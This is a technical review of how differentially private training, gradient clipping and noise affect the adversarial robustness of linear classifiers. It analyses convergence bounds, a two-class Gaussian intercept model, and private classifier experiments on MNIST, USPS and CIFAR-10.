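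R is the length of a reference classifier that the proof compares with gradient descent. Let w* be the unit vector with margin γ. Rescaling w* to length ln T/γ gives every example a score of at least ln T, and so a loss of at most ln(1 + 1/T). Gradient descent takes time to reach a vector this long, which explains the term R²/(2ηT). An attacker reduces every example's margin by c, so the reference classifier needs length ln T/(γ − c) to achieve the same loss. For c = 0.4γ, this multiplies R² by 2.8.

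This argument comes from *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019), which studies adversarial training without privacy. Its results are more encouraging than the factor of 2.8 suggests. With a suitable c, the weights in adversarial training approach the direction with the largest margin at a rate of about 1/√T, compared with only 1/ln T for ordinary gradient descent.

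The noise added for privacy contributes two terms containing dν². The term inside the brackets comes from the noise in the first step and decreases as 1/T. The proof could use η²dν² there, which is smaller. The other term, ηdν², does not decrease with T because every step adds new noise. This term is the same with and without adversarial training.

The noise and the attack budget c interact only through the product of A and dν². Adversarial training makes A smaller, so this cross term is negative, and privacy adds slightly less to the adversarial bound than to the ordinary one. Under the conditions of the proof, A always lies between 1 and 2, so one can replace it with 2 in all four bounds, which removes the cross term. The cross term therefore does not show that privacy and robustness help each other.

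The bounds become more informative at a fixed privacy budget. Setting C = 1 gives ν² = T/(2ρn²), so the lasting term is ηTd/(2ρn²), which grows with the number of steps. The term R²/(ηT) shrinks with it. Choosing ηT to balance the two leaves a loss of about

√(2d/ρ) · ln T / (n(γ − c)).

The number of examples must therefore grow as √d/(γ − c). When c is a fixed fraction of γ, this is of order √d/γ, the same as Ghazi and colleagues' lower bound for proper learners.

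### Whether privacy widens the gap

Hayes and colleagues compare the adversarial loss after adversarial training with the ordinary loss after ordinary training. They report that privacy widens the gap between the two, more so in higher dimensions, and that the gap closes as training continues. Their evidence is a plot of the bounds for d = 10, ν = 0.25, γ = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.1, with further curves for other values of d.

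The bounds do not support the claim about dimension. The lasting term ηdν² is the same in both, so it cancels in the difference and leaves only the negative cross term. After 100 steps without noise, the adversarial bound is 0.23 higher than the ordinary one. With noise, it is 0.22 higher at d = 10 and 0.41 lower at d = 1,000. The difference can grow with d only in absolute value. The bounds do support the claim that the gap closes, since every term in the difference shrinks as T grows.

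Hayes and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are tight, and in this example the bounds are very loose. Zero weights give a loss of 0.69, but the bound for ordinary training without privacy falls below that value only after about 600 steps. The lasting term ηdν² is 0.0625 at d = 10 and 6.25 at d = 1,000, which is nine times the loss at zero weights. The bounds are loose partly because the noise is extreme. With 10,000 examples and 100 steps, ν = 0.25 corresponds to ρ = 0.000008. At ρ = 0.5, ν would be 0.001 and the lasting term only 0.0001 at d = 1,000.

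The example is also degenerate, because a margin of 1 in the unit ball requires yx = w* for every training point, so the dataset consists of one point and its mirror image. The ordinary loss then depends only on w·w*. After 100 steps, this loss is about 0.11 in any dimension, while the bound is above 14 at d = 1,000.

In this simple example, a direct calculation of the gap confirms the claim about dimension. Noise in the unused directions does not affect the ordinary loss, but it lengthens w and so raises c‖w‖2. At d = 1,000, the noise vector has a length of about 7.9 after 100 steps, compared with a score of 2.2. For a classifier from ordinary private training, the gap between the two losses on the same weights rises from 0.02 without noise to 0.12 with it. If each loss is measured after its own kind of training, as Hayes and colleagues do, the gap rises from 0.02 to only about 0.04, because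 adversarial training partly compensates for the noise. Adversarial training raises the flipping distance r2 from about a quarter to about a third, compared with 1 without noise.

Longer training closes the gap only for the adversarially trained classifier. In ordinary private training, the length of the noise vector grows as √T, while the score grows only as ln T. By step 10,000 the noise vector has length about 79, so an attacker with c = 0.1 can lower the score by about 8, more than the typical score of 7. Adversarial training keeps raising the score until it exceeds c‖w‖2, so its loss continues to fall. But it raises the score little beyond that, and r2 drifts down towards c.

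Song and colleagues give the general reason for this difference. For ordinary losses, their proof replaces ηdν² with ηkν²/2, where k is the rank of the data. The proof does not cover the adversarial loss, which also depends on ‖w‖2 and therefore on the noise in every direction. For that loss, the dependence on d can be real.

Hayes and colleagues use the same example to show the benefit of adversarial training without privacy. To bound the adversarial loss after ordinary training, they add c(1 + η(T − 1)) to the ordinary bound, because the weights can grow by at most η per step. After 1,000 steps this adds about 10, but the actual adversarial loss is about 0.02. Both kinds of training keep w exactly in the direction of w* in this example, so they produce the same classifier, and the large benefit in the plot comes entirely from the loose bound. A higher upper bound does not imply a higher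 loss, so the paper's ranking of the four methods by their bounds does not establish how their losses rank.

The proofs also have gaps. They require c < γ/2, although a robust linear classifier exists for every c below γ. They assume that the loss falls at every step, which noise can prevent; the usual remedy is to bound the average loss over the run instead of the final loss. They also need a lower bound on ‖w‖2, because the curvature of c‖w‖2 is unbounded near w = 0. Without noise, every step moves w further along w*, which guarantees such a bound, but noise can push w back. This step is probably repairable, since in high dimensions the noise makes a very short w unlikely, but the paper extends the noise-free argument without addressing the problem.

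### Curvature, clipping and noise

Hayes and colleagues also try to explain why robust private training is difficult, using the curvature of the loss. They take high curvature at the solution as a sign that the classifier will do worse on new data. For a single example, they calculate that the largest curvature at the minimum of the adversarial loss is

c/(2‖w‖2),

and that it occurs in every direction perpendicular to w. A larger attack budget therefore makes the minimum sharper. So does a smaller clipping norm, because they assume that it leads to shorter weights.

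Privacy noise has the opposite effect in this formula because it makes w longer. Hayes and colleagues bound the expected length after one noisy step by √(‖w − ηg‖2² + dν²), where g is the average gradient. The update multiplies the noise by η, so the second term should be η²dν². The missing η² makes this term 100 times too large in their illustration. An upper bound also can't show that the length increases, although mean-zero noise never reduces the expected length. If curvature were the explanation, noise should help. But in their logistic regressions on digit images, stronger privacy went with higher curvature.

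A more basic problem is that the calculation sets the gradient to zero, which requires yx = c·w/‖w‖2 and hence ‖x‖2 = c. The attacker can then move the input to the origin, where every linear classifier without an intercept has a score of zero. The adversarial loss at this minimum is therefore ln 2, the same as for zero weights. If c is smaller than ‖x‖2, no minimum exists, because a longer weight vector can always reduce the loss further. Li and colleagues prove the same for whole datasets whenever c is below the margin. The formula therefore describes only the case in which robust training achieves nothing, not the separable problem in the convergence bounds.

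One can still calculate the curvature at any point during training. In directions where neither the data nor the weights have a component, it is the average of sc/‖w‖2 over the examples. Hayes and colleagues' formula is the case s = 1/2. As the classifier becomes confident under attack, s falls and ‖w‖2 grows, so this curvature approaches zero.

Ordinary training never corrects noise in unused directions, but adversarial training multiplies the weights there by 1 − ηcs/‖w‖2 at each step, which is weight decay of strength μ = cs/‖w‖2. The curvature that Hayes and colleagues treat as an obstacle therefore also removes some of the noise that shortens the flipping distance. This effect weakens as ‖w‖2 grows and stops once the classifier comfortably withstands perturbations of size c.

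Curvature alone can't determine how robust a linear classifier is, because curvature depends on the scale of w and r2 does not. For example, a developer who uses a smaller clipping threshold C can train with a higher learning rate and obtain weights of the same length.

### Newer bounds and exact dynamics

Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, prove a convergence bound for a related problem. Several sites jointly train a linear classifier with K classes, and each adds Gaussian noise to the updates it shares. Their adversary has a limit on its average change over the dataset, and can concentrate its changes on a few examples or alter some labels, whereas in adversarial training every example has the same limit c. The worst-case loss contains a direct penalty on differences between the classes' weight vectors, and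 this penalty does not shrink as the classifier becomes confident.

The privacy term in Hernandez and colleagues' bound is proportional to √(Kd)/(nε√T), where n is the number of examples at a site and ε is the budget for one round. If the total budget is fixed, ε has to shrink roughly as 1/√T, and the term levels off at a value proportional to √(Kd)/n. This agrees with the √d/n obtained by balancing the terms of Hayes and colleagues' bounds. Hernandez and colleagues bound an average over the run, so they do not need the loss to fall at every step, but their result is still only an upper bound.

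Exact results exist for each half of the problem. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses adversarial training that uses each example once, with inputs from two Gaussian classes and with d and the number of examples growing in proportion. In this limit the adversarial loss follows a predictable curve, which one can compute from a system of differential equations. The theory covers logistic regression, but the results are simplest for the squared loss with a single Gaussian class. There, adversarial training behaves almost like ordinary training with an adjustable learning rate and weight decay of strength

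μ = (c² + 0.8c/q)/(1 + 0.8cq),

where q is ‖w‖2 divided by the root-mean-square prediction error and 0.8 stands for √(2/π). With c = 0.1, μ is 0.083 at q = 1 and 0.010 at q = 10, so the decay weakens as the errors become small relative to the weights. If q settles down, a direction in which the inputs have variance v ends up with a share v/(v + μ) of its ideal weight. Directions with little variance lose most of theirs, which is desirable against an attacker. Sabelli's model has no privacy noise and no clipping, however.

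Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) model the privacy noise but not an attacker in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*. They study the squared loss with a fixed weight decay and no gradient clipping, and split the expected error into three parts, due to noise-free training, the random choice of examples and the privacy noise. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) covers clipping, including clipping norms below the typical gradient length, but also does not model an attacker.

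Sabelli and Lin et al. both approximate training by a continuous random process, but their noise terms differ in a way that matters for robustness. In Sabelli's equation for a single class, the randomness comes from the examples, so it vanishes in directions where the inputs do not vary. Lin et al. add noise of equal strength in all directions. Putting that noise into Sabelli's equation would show exactly how far adversarial training can offset the growth of ‖w‖2, at least for the squared loss without clipping, but no published analysis appears to have done this.

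## A linear model in which private training improves robustness

In the preceding sections, the noise that private training adds to the weights shortened flipping distances. Bu and Zhang study a linear classifier whose weights are fixed, so private training sets only the intercept. In this model, gradient clipping can move the decision boundary so that the private classifier withstands attacks better than the most accurate classifier does.

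### Two classes with unequal spread

The two classes are equally common, and each has a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Class +1 has mean (θ, …, θ) and class −1 has mean (−θ, …, −θ). Within each class, the features are independent, with standard deviation σ in class −1 and Kσ in class +1, where K > 1. In this section, σ is the spread of the data and not the privacy noise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *To be Robust or to be Fair* to explain why adversarial training harms some classes more than others.

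The classifier gives every feature a weight of 1 and predicts the sign of x1 + … + xd + b. Equal weights are the best choice against any ℓ∞ attack of size c below θ. All weight vectors with ‖w‖2 = 1 give scores with the same spread, but under attack the class means lie at most (θ − c)‖w‖1 on either side of the intercept. Equal weights make ‖w‖1 as large as possible and so keep the classes furthest apart.

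The attacker can move the sum of the features by c in each coordinate, or cd in total. Without an attack, the sum in class −1 has mean −dθ and standard deviation √d·σ. The attack raises the mean to −d(θ − c), and the classifier errs when the sum plus b is positive. In class +1 the attack lowers the mean to d(θ − c), and the standard deviation is K times larger. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified is

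½ Φ((b − d(θ − c)) / (√d·σ)) + ½ Φ((−b − d(θ − c)) / (K√d·σ)).

This robust error is one minus the robust accuracy, and c = 0 gives the ordinary error.

### The best intercept for each attack size

Raising b helps the wide class and hurts the narrow one. At the best intercept, a small change gains as much in one class as it loses in the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation, whose relevant solution is

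b_c = d(θ − c)(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K√(4d²(θ − c)²/(K² − 1)² + dσ²q),

with q = 2 ln K/(K² − 1). Xu and colleagues prove that b_c falls by at least d(K − 1)/(K + 1) for each unit of c.

Bu and Zhang's plots use K = 4, σ = 0.2, θ = 1 and d = 2. With these values, the best intercept b is 1.09 with no attack and 1.00 under an attack of size c = 0.075. At b = 1.09, the boundary is where the two features add up to −1.09, which is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class and 2.7 from the mean of the wide class. The attack moves every sum by 0.15, or about 0.5 standard deviations for the narrow class and 0.13 for the wide class. The boundary therefore has to move away from the narrow class, which lowers b.

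The table gives the error of three intercepts at three attack sizes.

| Intercept | No attack | c = 0.075 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09, best with no attack | 0.19% | 0.42% | 7.7% |
| 1.00, best at c = 0.075 | 0.21% | 0.36% | 4.7% |
| 0.70, best at c = 0.3 | 0.43% | 0.61% | 1.9% |

At an attack size of c = 0.075, which Bu and Zhang use in their illustration, the best intercept lowers the error by only 0.06 percentage points. A lower intercept can help a lot against stronger attacks.

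In exchange, the wide class's error without an attack rises from 0.31% at b = 1.09 to 0.86% at b = 0.70, while the narrow class's error drops to almost zero. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a deep network on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the error without an attack from 11.3% to 34.8% on cats but only from 1.8% to 6.1% on cars.

The results carry over to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 perturbation of length c moves the sum by c√d instead of cd, so it has the same effect as an ℓ∞ perturbation of size c/√d.

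### What the two theorems say about private classifiers

Theorem 2 in Bu and Zhang's paper applies to any private intercept below b_0, the intercept that maximizes accuracy. As the attack size c grows, b_c falls continuously from b_0, so it must equal the private intercept at some attack size c*. Against attacks of that size, the private classifier is the most robust of all linear classifiers.

The attack size c* depends on the intercept after training rather than being chosen in advance. In the example, a classifier with b = 0 satisfies the theorem with c* = 0.76. It is therefore the most robust linear classifier at that attack size, even if training never moved the intercept from zero. An attack of that size still fools it on 19% of inputs.

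The theorem's claim about all linear classifiers also requires an intercept no lower than the one that is best at c = θ, which is −0.49 in the example. Once c exceeds θ, the attacker can push each class mean past zero, and equal weights are no longer the best choice because a classifier that uses a single feature is less exposed to the attack.

Theorem 3 fixes the attack size and compares the private classifier with the accuracy-optimal one. Suppose that

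c(K² + 1)/(2K) < |θ − c| + θ,

which in the example means c < 0.64. If the private intercept lies between b_c and b_0, the private classifier has a lower robust error than the accuracy-optimal one. In addition, any intercept with a lower ordinary error has a higher robust error, so no other intercept is better on both counts. Economists call such a choice Pareto optimal.

As b rises above b_c, the robust error grows to a peak and then declines towards 50%. The condition on c ensures that b_0 lies before the peak. This condition is mild, because beyond the peak the accuracy-optimal classifier would be wrong under attack more than half the time.

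Neither theorem uses differential privacy. Every intercept between b_c and b_0 is Pareto optimal, including one a developer gets by training without privacy and then subtracting 0.05. The case for private training therefore depends on the separate claim that private training tends to leave the intercept in this range.

### How clipping moves the intercept

When the intercept b is the only trained parameter, an example's gradient is −y·s, where s is again largest for badly misclassified examples. Each example in class +1 therefore raises b in proportion to s, and each example in class −1 lowers it in the same way. Clipping limits the magnitude of each example's gradient to C.

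Bu and Zhang argue that with a small enough C, every example's gradient has the same size, so the two equally large classes balance. This makes the robust intercept b_c a stationary point, where training can come to rest. Without clipping, they argue, b_c is not stationary, because the wide class has more examples far on the wrong side, and their larger gradients push the intercept up towards b_0. They set the privacy noise to zero here, reasoning that it adds variance to the gradient without changing its mean.

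This explains why training could stay at b_c but not why it would move there. If every example pulls with strength C, the classes balance at every intercept, and training without noise stays wherever it started. In practice, the examples that the classifier gets right with confidence upset this balance, since their s is below C and clipping leaves them unchanged.

Song and colleagues show that for a convex loss on a linear model, clipped gradient descent still minimizes a convex objective, though a different one from the original. This makes it possible to work out where training settles. For the logistic loss with C = 0.1 and only b trained, the new objective matches the logistic loss wherever y times the score exceeds 2.2 and continues as a straight line below that.

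Bu and Zhang do not name the loss in their simulation. The following intercepts come from a numerical calculation for the example with the logistic loss, unlimited data and no noise. In the second row, both weights are fixed at 10 instead of 1, and the intercepts are divided by 10 to make them comparable.

| Fixed weights | Without clipping | With C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.96 |

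Clipping lowers the intercept in both rows, as Bu and Zhang's account suggests, because it most reduces the influence of the wide class's badly misclassified examples. With weights of 10, the rest of their account also holds. Ordinary training ends close to b_0 = 1.09, clipping lowers the intercept to 0.96, and the robust error at c = 0.075 falls from 0.40% to 0.37%.

With weights of 1, the scores are so small that even correctly classified examples have a large pull. At b = 1.00 the average pull is 0.27 in the narrow class and 0.08 in the wide one, so ordinary training pushes the intercept down and away from b_0. The intercept ends at 0.2, far below the best value for a small attack. Clipping lowers it further and raises the robust error at c = 0.075 from 1.8% to 4.3%. The shift is in the same direction as before, but whether it helps depends on the loss, the scale of the weights and where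 training would have ended without clipping.

Other researchers usually treat this shift as a defect. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, object that clipping biases the average gradient, whose direction comes mainly from misclassified examples. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) gives two examples in which this bias alone can prevent convergence, though it notes that private training often works well with a small clipping norm. Song and colleagues warn that if the norm is too small, the training loss can stay above its minimum by a constant amount, however long training lasts.

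*Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which the numbers −1, −1 and 2 each pull an estimate towards themselves, with a strength that grows with distance. Without clipping, the estimate settles at their mean, 0. With C = 1, the 2 loses much of its influence and the pulls balance at −0.5. (The paper's formula gives 2/3, where they do not balance.) Clipping thus moves the estimate from the mean towards the median. In Bu and Zhang's model, the extreme examples come mostly from the wide class, and reducing their influence happens to move the boundary in the direction that protects the narrow class.

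### Noise in a single coordinate

The model does not contradict the earlier results on dimension, because the privacy noise enters only b. The flipping distances are r2 = |x1 + … + xd + b|/√d and r∞ = |x1 + … + xd + b|/d. Noise in b changes the numerators, but the denominators are norms of the fixed weights, so they cannot grow with the noise as they do when noise is added to each of the d weights. Noise of a given size in b changes r2 by 1/√d of that size, so its effect shrinks as d increases.

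The other dimension-dependent results also require noisy or unknown weights. In the lasting term ηdν² of the bounds by Hayes and colleagues, d is the number of coordinates that receive noise, so training only an intercept would reduce the term to ην². The lower bounds of Ghazi and colleagues apply to learners that have to find the direction of the best weight vector from private data, which is the hard part. Here the classifier already has that direction.

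The noise can still affect the intercept. Bu and Zhang's simulation uses 10,000 examples in batches of 1,000, 50 passes over the data and a learning rate of 8. The private intercept is close to 1.00, as their argument predicts. But the privacy budget is loose, at ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁴, so the factor e^ε is about 3.3 million. These values miss both limits in a rule of thumb cited by Béthune and colleagues, that even mild guarantees need an ε of at most 10 and a δ below 1/n, which is 10⁻⁴ here.

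A tighter privacy budget could change the outcome. With C = 0.1, the value in Bu and Zhang's plot of clipped gradients, the earlier formula for full-batch training gives the intercept noise a standard deviation of about 0.015 at ε = 15 and 0.18 at ε = 1. The accuracy-optimal intercept and the best one for c = 0.075 differ by only 0.10. If the intercept at ε = 1 averaged 1.00, about three runs in ten would end above 1.09, where the private classifier is less robust than the accuracy-optimal one. This estimate ignores any correction by later gradients, but that correction is small when clipping makes almost all the pulls equal. With 100,000 examples, the standard deviation at ε = 1 would fall to 0.018, and such runs would be very rare.

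### If training also sets the weights

A private linear classifier normally has to learn its weights, which adds noise to every coordinate again. We can compare the two effects in the same Gaussian model by setting d = 10,000 and dividing θ and the attack size by 71. The problem is then exactly as hard as with two features, and the errors in the table stay the same, but an attack of size 0.075 becomes 0.0011.

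Most of each input is now random variation, and the gradients agree poorly. About 7% of a clipped gradient's length lies along the best direction for inputs in the narrow class, and 1.8% for inputs in the wide class, so the agreement a from the earlier formula is about 0.044. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.02, the noise vector is slightly longer than the noise-free weights and reduces r2 to 66% of its former value. With the intercept that maximizes accuracy, the ordinary error rises from 0.19% to 2.6%, and the robust error from 0.42% to 4.5%. Lowering the intercept as before reduces the robust error only to 3.9%.

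With ten times as many examples, the noise raises the robust error only from 0.42% to 0.44%, and the lower intercept reduces it to 0.38%. Private training could therefore produce a more robust classifier than the accuracy-optimal one even with learned weights, provided that clipping produces a suitable intercept.

It is unclear whether clipping would do so, because the equal-pull argument fails once training also sets the weights. Clipping then applies to the gradient for the weights and the intercept together, and the intercept's share shrinks as the input's length grows. In the example with 10,000 features, inputs have a length of about 20 in the narrow class and 80 in the wide one, so after clipping, a narrow-class example pulls on the intercept about four times as hard as a wide-class example. This pushes b down, possibly well past the robust value.

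Extending Bu and Zhang's result to training all the parameters would require showing that clipped training leaves the intercept in the useful range relative to the weights, and that the gain exceeds the loss from d noisy weights. They expect this analysis to be difficult and leave it to future work. They also describe the setting of their theorems as training only the last layer of a pre-trained network, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but that layer has a trained weight for every feature.

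*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* does cover learned weights and cites Bu and Zhang's analysis as the linear case. Besides the noise term described earlier, its bound on the loss under attack has a clipping term that grows with the number of steps times the clipping norm. Both terms limit how much an attacker can gain from large weights. In Bu and Zhang's model, however, robustness improves because of where the boundary between two unequal classes lies. Neither term measures that position, so the bound cannot confirm or rule out the same benefit in a network.

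## Experiments on private linear classifiers

Researchers usually measure a neural network's robustness by attacking it and counting the test inputs it still classifies correctly. This method can overstate robustness but never understate it, because a stronger attack might have caused more errors. For a linear classifier that works directly on the input, a formula gives the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so robust accuracy can be calculated exactly without running an attack.

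### Exact distances with ten classes

Most of the experiments have ten classes instead of two. The classifier then has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. To change the prediction from class y to class j, an attacker must make their two scores equal. The boundary between the two classes is that of an ordinary linear classifier with weight vector w_y − w_j, and the attacker picks the nearest of the nine boundaries. Without intercepts, the flipping distance is

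r2 = min over j ≠ y of (w_y − w_j)·x / ‖w_y − w_j‖2.

For r∞, the denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the same difference. For robust accuracy, y is the correct class, so a misclassified input has a negative distance and always counts as an error.

Privacy noise can do more harm with more than two classes than with two. Subtracting one class's weight vector from another's cancels what they have in common, but their noise is independent and adds up. For example, two weight vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° have a difference of length 1. Noise of length 0.5 in each becomes noise of length 0.71 in the difference, which cuts the flipping distance to about 82% of its noiseless value. In a two-class model with a single weight vector of length 1, noise of length 0.5 would cut it to 89%.

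### Handwritten digits

Ghazi and colleagues use this formula to test their DP Batch Perceptron on MNIST and on USPS, a smaller set of US mail digits with 7,291 training images of 16 by 16 pixels. They train one halfspace per class in a single pass over the data and repeat each experiment 20 times. For simplicity, they drop the private stopping rule and keep the final weights. They tune the batch size and the margin below which an example counts as a mistake, and set δ to 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and 10⁻⁴ for USPS. They measure perturbations on pixel values between 0 and 1. An MNIST image has a length of about 9 on this scale, so a perturbation of length 1 is roughly a tenth as long as the image.

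Every training image affects all ten halfspaces, so meeting a given privacy budget for the whole model requires √10 (about 3.2) times as much noise as meeting it for one halfspace. The description of the experiments does not specify whether ε is the budget for the whole model or for one halfspace.

Ghazi and colleagues plot robust accuracy at different privacy budgets without giving exact values, and conclude that the private halfspaces keep competitive accuracy. The earlier formula for noisy gradient descent suggests that MNIST is an easy case. With 60,000 images, 784 pixels and ε = 1, privacy noise should leave more than 99.9% of r2 if the gradients agree moderately well (a = 0.1), and 98% if they agree poorly (a = 0.01). For USPS, the same calculation gives 99.6% and 73%. These are only rough estimates because the formula covers two classes and a different algorithm, but they suggest that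 any effect of dimension on MNIST would be small.

The paper also compares the halfspaces with a small convolutional network trained by DP-SGD for 60 passes over the data. Since no practical formula exists for the network, Ghazi and colleagues attack it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in small steps that make a chosen wrong class more likely, and after each step brings it back within the permitted distance.

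On MNIST at ε = 0.5, the halfspaces and the network are about equally accurate on clean images, but the network's robust accuracy falls much faster as the perturbations grow. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the network is more accurate at small perturbations, but the halfspaces are more accurate once the perturbations are large enough. Because the attack can only overstate the network's robustness, the halfspaces' advantage at larger perturbations may be greater than measured.

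The results on USPS follow the same pattern at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. At ε = 2, however, the convolutional network has slightly higher robust accuracy than the halfspace at most perturbation sizes, though a stronger attack might remove this lead. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, because a halfspace and a convolutional network would differ in robustness even without noise.

In an appendix experiment closer to the question, Ghazi and colleagues train a private support vector machine using DP-SGD with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Like the perceptron, this model is a set of halfspaces, and here the robust accuracies of both are exact. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the perceptron is more robust than the support vector machine on MNIST and less robust on USPS. Noisy gradient descent is therefore not consistently worse than an algorithm designed for robustness, at least on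 small images.

In another experiment, Ghazi and colleagues pass each image through random sines and cosines, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, and train the halfspaces on the result. This raises clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. Because the added step is nonlinear, they can no longer compute robustness exactly. Instead, they calculate a minimum distance that an image must move before its predicted class changes, by dividing the gap between two scores by a bound on how fast that gap can change across the input space. As perturbations grow, the guaranteed robust accuracy soon drops below the network's measured accuracy. But the guarantee may understate the kernel classifier's robustness, and the attack may overstate the network's, so it remains unclear which is more robust.

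### Curvature in 5,000 logistic regressions

Hayes and colleagues trained 5,000 ten-class logistic regressions on MNIST to test their explanation of why robust private training is difficult. They used adversarial training throughout and varied its attack budget c. For 2,500 of the models they also varied the clipping norm and added no noise, so these models are not private. For the other 2,500 they varied ε. For each model they recorded the test accuracy and the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

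Curvature was lowest with a small attack budget c and a large clipping norm. When the clipping norm was close to zero, training hardly worked and curvature was high for every c. When c was near 0.1, curvature stayed high even with a larger clipping norm. The private models followed the same pattern, with ε in place of the clipping norm. Among both the private and non-private models, those with lower curvature tended to have higher test accuracy.

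Hayes and colleagues interpret this as support for their explanation. But both measurements could also reflect how far training had progressed, because the curvature of the logistic loss decreases as a classifier becomes more confident. If tight clipping kept a model close to its starting point, the model would have high curvature and low accuracy without one causing the other.

The experiment also does not measure robustness directly, since it reports test accuracy only on clean images. The 5,000 sets of weights and a formula for the flipping distance would have been enough to compute exact robust accuracy with little extra work. This would have directly tested how clipping, noise and adversarial training change flipping distances.

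### The learning rate as a confounder

Bu and Zhang report the most favourable results for private training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they freeze SimCLRv2, a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and train only the final linear layer on its features, as Tramèr and Boneh did in 2020 to obtain accurate private models.

The next table shows how the learning rate affects accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack that changes each pixel by at most 2/255. The private models have ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Private training here scales every example's gradient to the same length, so the clipping norm has no separate effect and only the learning rate needs to be chosen.

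| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, attacked | Non-private, clean | Non-private, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | not tested | not tested |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |

From the top row to the bottom, the private classifier's clean accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points and its robust accuracy falls by 54 points. The privacy guarantee is the same in every row. A developer who looks only at clean accuracy would choose a rate of 1/2. Choosing 1/16 instead lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and raises robust accuracy from 27% to 79%.

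Conclusions about the effect of privacy can therefore depend on the learning rate. Comparing the most accurate private classifier with the most accurate non-private one suggests that privacy lowers robust accuracy by 29 points, but comparing the most robust of each suggests that privacy raises it by 1.5 points, from 79.57% to 81.03%. This gain is small. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each figure, and the table does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

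A low learning rate probably works like early stopping. Gradient descent from zero weights first fits the directions in which the features vary most, and fits the others more slowly. Fitting these slower directions raises clean accuracy slightly but can tilt the decision boundary, much as in Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting. This would explain why the non-private classifier also becomes easier to fool as the learning rate rises. At learning rates of 1/4 and above, the private classifier loses considerably more robustness, as one would expect if accumulated noise adds to the tilt.

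If a developer tries several learning rates on the private data and keeps the best, the choice itself reveals something about the data. The ε of a single training run does not account for this privacy loss.

### The headline comparison

In their abstract, Bu and Zhang report that a private classifier with ε = 2 reaches 72% robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, 9 points above its non-private counterpart. Against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, it reaches 69%, 16 points above the non-private one. They chose both classifiers' settings for robustness, using a weaker attack of 2/255 to choose them for the ℓ∞ results.

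| Classifier | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Non-private | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Private with adversarial training | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Non-private with adversarial training | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

At 2/255, the attack size used for tuning, the first two rows differ by only about 1 point. The large gap appears at attack sizes for which the non-private classifier was not tuned, and a lower learning rate might have served it better there. Private training also had two settings to tune, the learning rate and the clipping norm, while non-private training had only the learning rate.

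With adversarial training, the non-private classifier leads instead, by 7.5 points at 4/255. Against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, adversarial training raises the non-private classifier's accuracy from 63.3% to 71.2%, almost the 72.0% that the private classifier reaches without it. Someone who wants robustness but doesn't need privacy would therefore gain little or nothing from private training.

The published settings probably contain a misprint that could mislead anyone repeating the experiment. For what appears to be the same private classifier, the appendix gives η = 4 with C = 0.0625 in one place (ηC = 1/4) and η = 0.0625 with C = 0.25 in another (ηC = 1/64). When most gradients are longer than the clipping norm C, η and C affect the result only through their product. In the learning-rate table, robust accuracy peaks at a rate of 1/64 and is only 58% at 1/4, so the first pair is probably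 the misprint.

### Separating noise from clipping

The same paper contains a cleaner test of privacy noise, although Bu and Zhang do not present it as one. They also train classifiers with the settings that Tramèr and Boneh chose for clean accuracy, including η = 4 and C = 0.1 at all three privacy budgets. Only the noise therefore changes between the private rows.

| | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
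|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 92.87% | 0.16% | 12.76% |
| ε = 4 | 93.41% | 9.69% | 40.97% |
| ε = 8 | 93.64% | 28.09% | 54.53% |
| Non-private | 94.55% | 15.99% | 35.95% |

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 2 lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, but it lowers robust accuracy by 28 points against the ℓ∞ attack and 42 points against the ℓ2 attack. The derivation for noisy weights predicts this pattern because the scores on clean inputs barely change while the flipping distances shrink.

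The private classifier at ε = 8 is more robust than the non-private one. Noise is unlikely to be the reason, because adding more makes the private classifiers worse. Clipping, which limits the influence of badly misclassified examples, is a more likely reason. Confirming this would require training on the same features with clipping but no noise. Bu and Zhang use clipping without noise in their simulation of a single trained intercept, but they don't report doing so on CIFAR-10.

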